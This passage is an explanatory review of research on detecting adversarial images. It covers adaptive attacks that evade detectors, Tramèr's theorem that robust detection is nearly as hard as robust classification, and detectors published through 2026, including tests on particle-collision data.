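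It also withstood their first adaptive attack, which used a version of G built from the variation between runs, and still detected 60% of the images. The variation score uses probabilities instead of logits, so again no single value of c worked well. They then dropped G and searched for an image that many randomly thinned copies of the network would all assign to the target class. When the copies agree, the predictions vary too little for the scheme to detect the image. This attack succeeded 98% of the time on MNIST, with a mean distortion of 3.68, up from 2.05. Yin and colleagues, who treat the scheme as the one to outperform, list a distortion of 1.1 for CIFAR-10.

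One other method from Feinman and colleagues measures how typical an image's inner-layer values are of the class the network assigns. Evading it on MNIST took slightly more distortion, 3.81. On CIFAR-10 it was useless, because 80% of adversarial images scored as more typical than their originals.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that five of the ten schemes added no robustness against an attacker with perfect knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The dropout result also shows how easily a test can mislead, because if they had stopped after their first adaptive attack, they would have reported that the defence caught most attacks even from someone who knew all about it.

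### Recommendations for testing a defence

In their talk, Carlini and Wagner give four pieces of advice to anyone proposing a defence. Researchers should not test only on MNIST, since a defence may depend on quirks of that dataset, such as its black borders. They should use a strong iterative attack, because a detector that catches 99% of FGSM images may catch far fewer of the images such an attack produces. They should attack the full defence, computing gradients through the detector as well as the classifier. And they should release their source code so that others can try to break the defence.

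On the third point, Carlini and Wagner warn that the most obvious loss function often makes a defence look much stronger than it is. An adaptive attack that fails may therefore only need a better loss function. They advise designers to test a defence against the three attackers, with zero, limited and perfect knowledge, as a first step.

Gong and colleagues had already followed two of the four recommendations by testing beyond MNIST and publishing their code, but their second-round attack did not target the full defence.

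## Can any detector withstand an attacker who knows about it?

Since 2017, researchers have developed better adaptive attacks and a theorem that helps to judge whether a detector's reported results are plausible. Designers have also trained detectors on adaptive attacks, which makes them harder to evade, but some of the best results may be partly due to weak attacks used in testing.

### Attacking one network at a time

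Metzen and colleagues' joint attack gave each network a fixed weight. A common version of this approach minimises

L_cls(x′) + λ · g(x′)

where L_cls is the classifier's loss for the label the attacker wants, g is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image, and λ is a weight that the attacker chooses.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, identified a flaw in this method that they call perturbation waste. Suppose λ = 1 and the detector already accepts the image with a score of −5, but the classifier still labels it correctly. A step that lowers the detector's score to −6 and raises the classifier's loss by 0.5 reduces the total by 0.5, so the attack can take that step even though it moves the image further from fooling the classifier. Since no pixel may change by more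 than ε, the attack can use up its permitted change on a detector it has already fooled. Tuning λ may not solve the problem, because the best value can change during the search.

Their first solution, selective gradient descent, works on one loss at a time. The attack follows only the classifier's gradient until the classifier gives the target label, then follows only the detector's gradient, switching back if the label changes. Yin and colleagues had attacked their own detectors in much the same way in 2019.

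The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so a step against one network can undo the last step against the other. A second version, orthogonal gradient descent, removes the part of each step that would affect the other network. If a is the best direction for fooling the classifier and b the best for fooling the detector, the attack on the classifier moves along

a − [(a · b) / (b · b)] b

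This direction is perpendicular to b, so a small step along it barely changes the detector's score. For a two-pixel image with a = (2, 1) and b = (−1, 0), brightening the first pixel helps fool the classifier but makes it harder to fool the detector. The formula gives (0, 1), so the attack leaves the first pixel unchanged and brightens the second.

Of the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked, Dense Layer Analysis is the most like Gong and colleagues' detector. Both are binary detectors, but Dense Layer Analysis takes the classifier's hidden activations as input instead of the image. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector accepted the image. With ε = 0.01 and a false positive rate of 5%, selective gradient descent succeeded 83% of the time, compared with at most 13% in the original evaluation. At ε = 0.031,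 or about 8 brightness steps, every attack succeeded. The detector's designers checked the adversarial images and confirmed the result.

The other three detectors looked for planted decoy patterns, unstable predictions and disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels. At ε = 0.01 and the same false positive rate, attacks on them succeeded at least 91% of the time, compared with 9% or less originally. Bryniarski and colleagues had rebuilt the neighbouring-pixel detector with a different final classifier.

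Neither version of the attack was always better. Orthogonal gradient descent succeeded only 37% of the time against Dense Layer Analysis at ε = 0.01, so a researcher who tried only that version might have concluded that the detector stopped most attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly to new defences.

### What a robust detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) offers a way to check a detector's results without attacking it. Its theorem is about a system that combines a classifier and a detector and either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust for a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered image within ε of x. Rejecting x counts as an error, so a system that rejects everything isn't robust. A classifier that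 can't reject images is robust only if it correctly labels every image within the given distance.

Tramèr proved that a system robust at ε can be turned into an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2 for at least as large a share of images. The new classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and output its label.
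3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the system is robust at ε for a clean image x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the system labels x̂, the label must be correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search will always find an image the system accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂.

The search might find a different image, x′. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third, so

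d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system accepts x′, which is within ε of x, so it must label x′ correctly too. The new classifier is therefore correct in every case.

Error-correcting codes follow the same logic. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer valid message.

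The construction also works in reverse. One can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a system that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. Robust detection and robust classification are therefore equally hard, apart from computing time and the factor of two in distance.

### Checking published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. If a paper didn't report the robust accuracy of the whole system, Tramèr estimated it by subtracting three error rates from 100%: the classifier's error on clean images, the detector's false positive rate, and the share of adversarial images the detector missed. This estimate is cautious because it counts an image twice if two of these errors affect it.

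Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best then known. Nine did so by more than 10 percentage points, and the smallest margin was 7% against 5%. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues' detector implied 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distortion of 1.45, while the best classifier reached 30%. Another detector's designers reported that it caught at least 95% of adaptive attacks on MNIST with an L2 distortion of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another within that limit.

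Most of these papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case, although a designer who reports that a detector catches FGSM images is not necessarily claiming that it catches other attacks too. The comparison shows how extraordinary a detector would have to be for the reported results to hold against every attack of the same size, but it doesn't show that the measurements were wrong.

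Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within the stated limit can succeed. The best certified CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, so the theorem predicts that a detector could reach 39% at 8/255. A separately developed certified detector reached 37%. With both distances doubled, the prediction was 33% and the detector reached 32%. Tramèr gives this match less weight because unlimited computing time could make it easier to certify a classifier.

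The theorem does not rule out detection, and it allows a detector to cover changes twice as large as a classifier can. The classifier it constructs is impractical, because searching every image within ε/2 would take far too long with a deep network. A good detector would therefore contradict known results only if extra computing time couldn't make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr doesn't claim to have proved that it couldn't, but notes that adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images. The difficulty is with new images, which suggests that classifiers need more data, and the construction doesn't add any.

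Gong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures allow the same calculation for their detector, which was not among the 14. Their classifier labelled 82.8% of clean images correctly. At ε = 0.03, the detector wrongly flagged 0.04% of clean images and missed 0.03% of adversarial ones, which leaves a robust accuracy of about 82.7%. If no attack of that size could do better than FGSM, the theorem would imply a classifier with 82.7% robust accuracy at ε = 0.015. The best classifier Tramèr cites reached about 79% at a similar size, 4/255 or 0.0157. The gap is small, but the implied classifier would lose almost no accuracy under attack.

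Gong and colleagues' own results already cast doubt on that assumption. Their detector caught only 0.3% of images with pixel changes of 0.01, and an attacker allowed changes of up to 0.03 can choose to make these smaller ones. If many of those images fool the classifier, the system is not robust to changes of up to 0.03.

### Training detectors on adaptive attacks

Metzen and colleagues' dynamic training was an early attempt to prepare a detector for adaptive attacks. Yin and colleagues extended this idea in 2019 by training a separate detector for each class. The detector for cats, for example, learned to distinguish real cat images from images of other things that an attack had altered so that the detector would classify them as cats. Evading their best models required a mean L2 distortion of 5.65 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.68 and 1.1 for the dropout scheme.

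In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) left the classifier unchanged and trained ordinary binary detectors on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step version of FGSM. The detectors were nearly perfect against PGD. But at ε = 16/255 and a 5% false positive rate, orthogonal gradient descent evaded them 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% of the time on both SVHN and a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

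They then retrained each detector on new images from the orthogonal attack, regenerating them as the detector changed. The attack's average success rate fell to 1% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on the other two image sets. The selective attack, which they had not used in training, succeeded at most 6% of the time against any detector. Most detectors also worked well when the attacker targeted a different classifier from the one used in training.

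The detectors may be less robust than this suggests. When Lapid and colleagues varied ε, the attacks generally succeeded more often as ε became smaller, up to 17% of the time. A perfect attack would never succeed less often at a larger ε, because an attacker who may make large changes can also make small ones. The attacks at 16/255 must therefore have missed some images that would have fooled both networks.

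Tramèr's theorem gives another reason for doubt. One CIFAR-10 classifier was 94% accurate on clean images, and its retrained detector stopped every attack with a false positive rate of 5%. Subtracting the false positive rate from the accuracy gives a robust accuracy of about 89% at a perturbation size of 16/255. By the theorem, this implies an equally robust classifier at half that size, 8/255, where the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's 2026 benchmark reaches only 75%.

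Lapid and colleagues also observed that, after retraining, the attack's loss stopped falling after a few steps and stayed far higher than before. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the attack was getting stuck, an ambiguity Metzen and colleagues had been unable to resolve. An attack by another team would be a better test, but Lapid and colleagues report only their own.

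### Detectors from late 2026

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) uses a second classifier, called a verifier, to check the first. The verifier is trained to recover the original label from images that an attack has altered to mislead both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives a low probability to the label that the first classifier chose. Detection therefore depends directly on robust classification, the problem that early detectors were meant to avoid.

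All the attacks were adapted to the verifier, which had a false positive rate of 5.1% to 5.6%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, 57% of the PGD images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. Two other attacks that limited the maximum change in the same way, but that the designers had not used in training, did no better. Training on adaptive attacks accounted for most of the verifier's resistance, since 99.8% of images got past it without this training. A binary detector that used the classifier's activations missed 98% under the same kind of attack.

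The verifier missed 96% of images on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN under a Carlini-Wagner-style attack it had not been trained on, with L2 distortion limited to 3.0. This limit allows more total change than the training limit of 8 brightness steps per value, which permits an L2 distortion of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. The verifier missed 38% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, possibly because the same total change is a weaker attack on a larger image.

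Even against the kind of attack it was trained on, the verifier would be hard to use where attacks are rare. If 1 in 1,000 CIFAR-10 inputs were adversarial, it would raise about 130 false alarms for every attack it caught. At the same ε, the most robust classifier in Bunzel's benchmark makes fewer mistakes without any detector. That classifier may have had a larger network or more training data, but the comparison suggests that making the main classifier robust can work better than adding a verifier to a weak one.

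A month earlier, the same researchers had tested a binary detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026). It uses a vision-language model, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, to compare each image with 70 general prompts about things such as animals, vehicles and food. The detector summarises the scores, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred, in 43 numbers. A small network then uses these numbers to label the image clean or adversarial.

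The detector's designers mostly report AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. When they trained and tested the detector on the same attack, its AUC was between 91% and 99.9%. When they trained it only on PGD and tested it on four other attacks, its AUC was between 90% and 99.8%. In one CIFAR-10 test, the detector caught 93% of PGD images with a false positive rate of 5%.

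None of those attacks took account of the detector. Against attacks that did, its AUC fell to between 77% and 86%. That was better than the four alternatives tested. But the paper describes these attacks only briefly and gives no false positive rate for them, so it is unclear how strong they were or how many false alarms the detector would raise.

Detectors that read a classifier's inner layers stop working when an engineer replaces the classifier. In *GraphRectify*, also from October 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep most of the old detector and train a small adapter that converts the new classifier's activations into a form the detector can use. Against four attacks aimed at both networks, the adapted detectors had an average AUC of 88%, compared with 84% for detectors trained from scratch. Their accuracy was 71%, and the paper gives no false positive rate.

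These attacks combined the losses in a fixed sum with equal weights, an approach that Bryniarski and colleagues had criticised. The attacks also may not have worked well, because the detectors' AUC was 84% against single-step FGSM but 91% against a 100-step attack, and more steps should normally help the attacker. In all three 2026 papers, the designers attacked their own detectors, so none of these detectors has had an outside test like the one Dense Layer Analysis failed.

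### False alarms on real data

In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) altered simulated particle collisions to fool a classifier while barely changing the results of the usual statistical checks. They then trained a binary detector to tell altered events from clean ones. On a Higgs boson dataset, the detector reduced the share of altered events that fooled the classifier from around 70% to between 5% and 8%. The attack in that test targeted other copies of the classifier and did not try to evade the detector.

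For another task, the researchers trained detectors only on simulated collisions, then tested them on real ones recorded in 2012 by CMS, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Nobody had altered these events, so every alarm was false. At strict settings, which required more than 80% confidence that an event was clean, the detector still accepted about 80% of the real events and flagged the rest. It did almost as well on real events as on simulated ones, so the switch to real data was not the main cause of the false alarms.

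Bechtle and colleagues trained the detector ten times and counted how many versions wrongly flagged each clean simulated event as altered. Two, three or four versions flagged the same event more often than chance would predict. Some clean events therefore seem to resemble altered ones in a way that retraining the detector does not fix.
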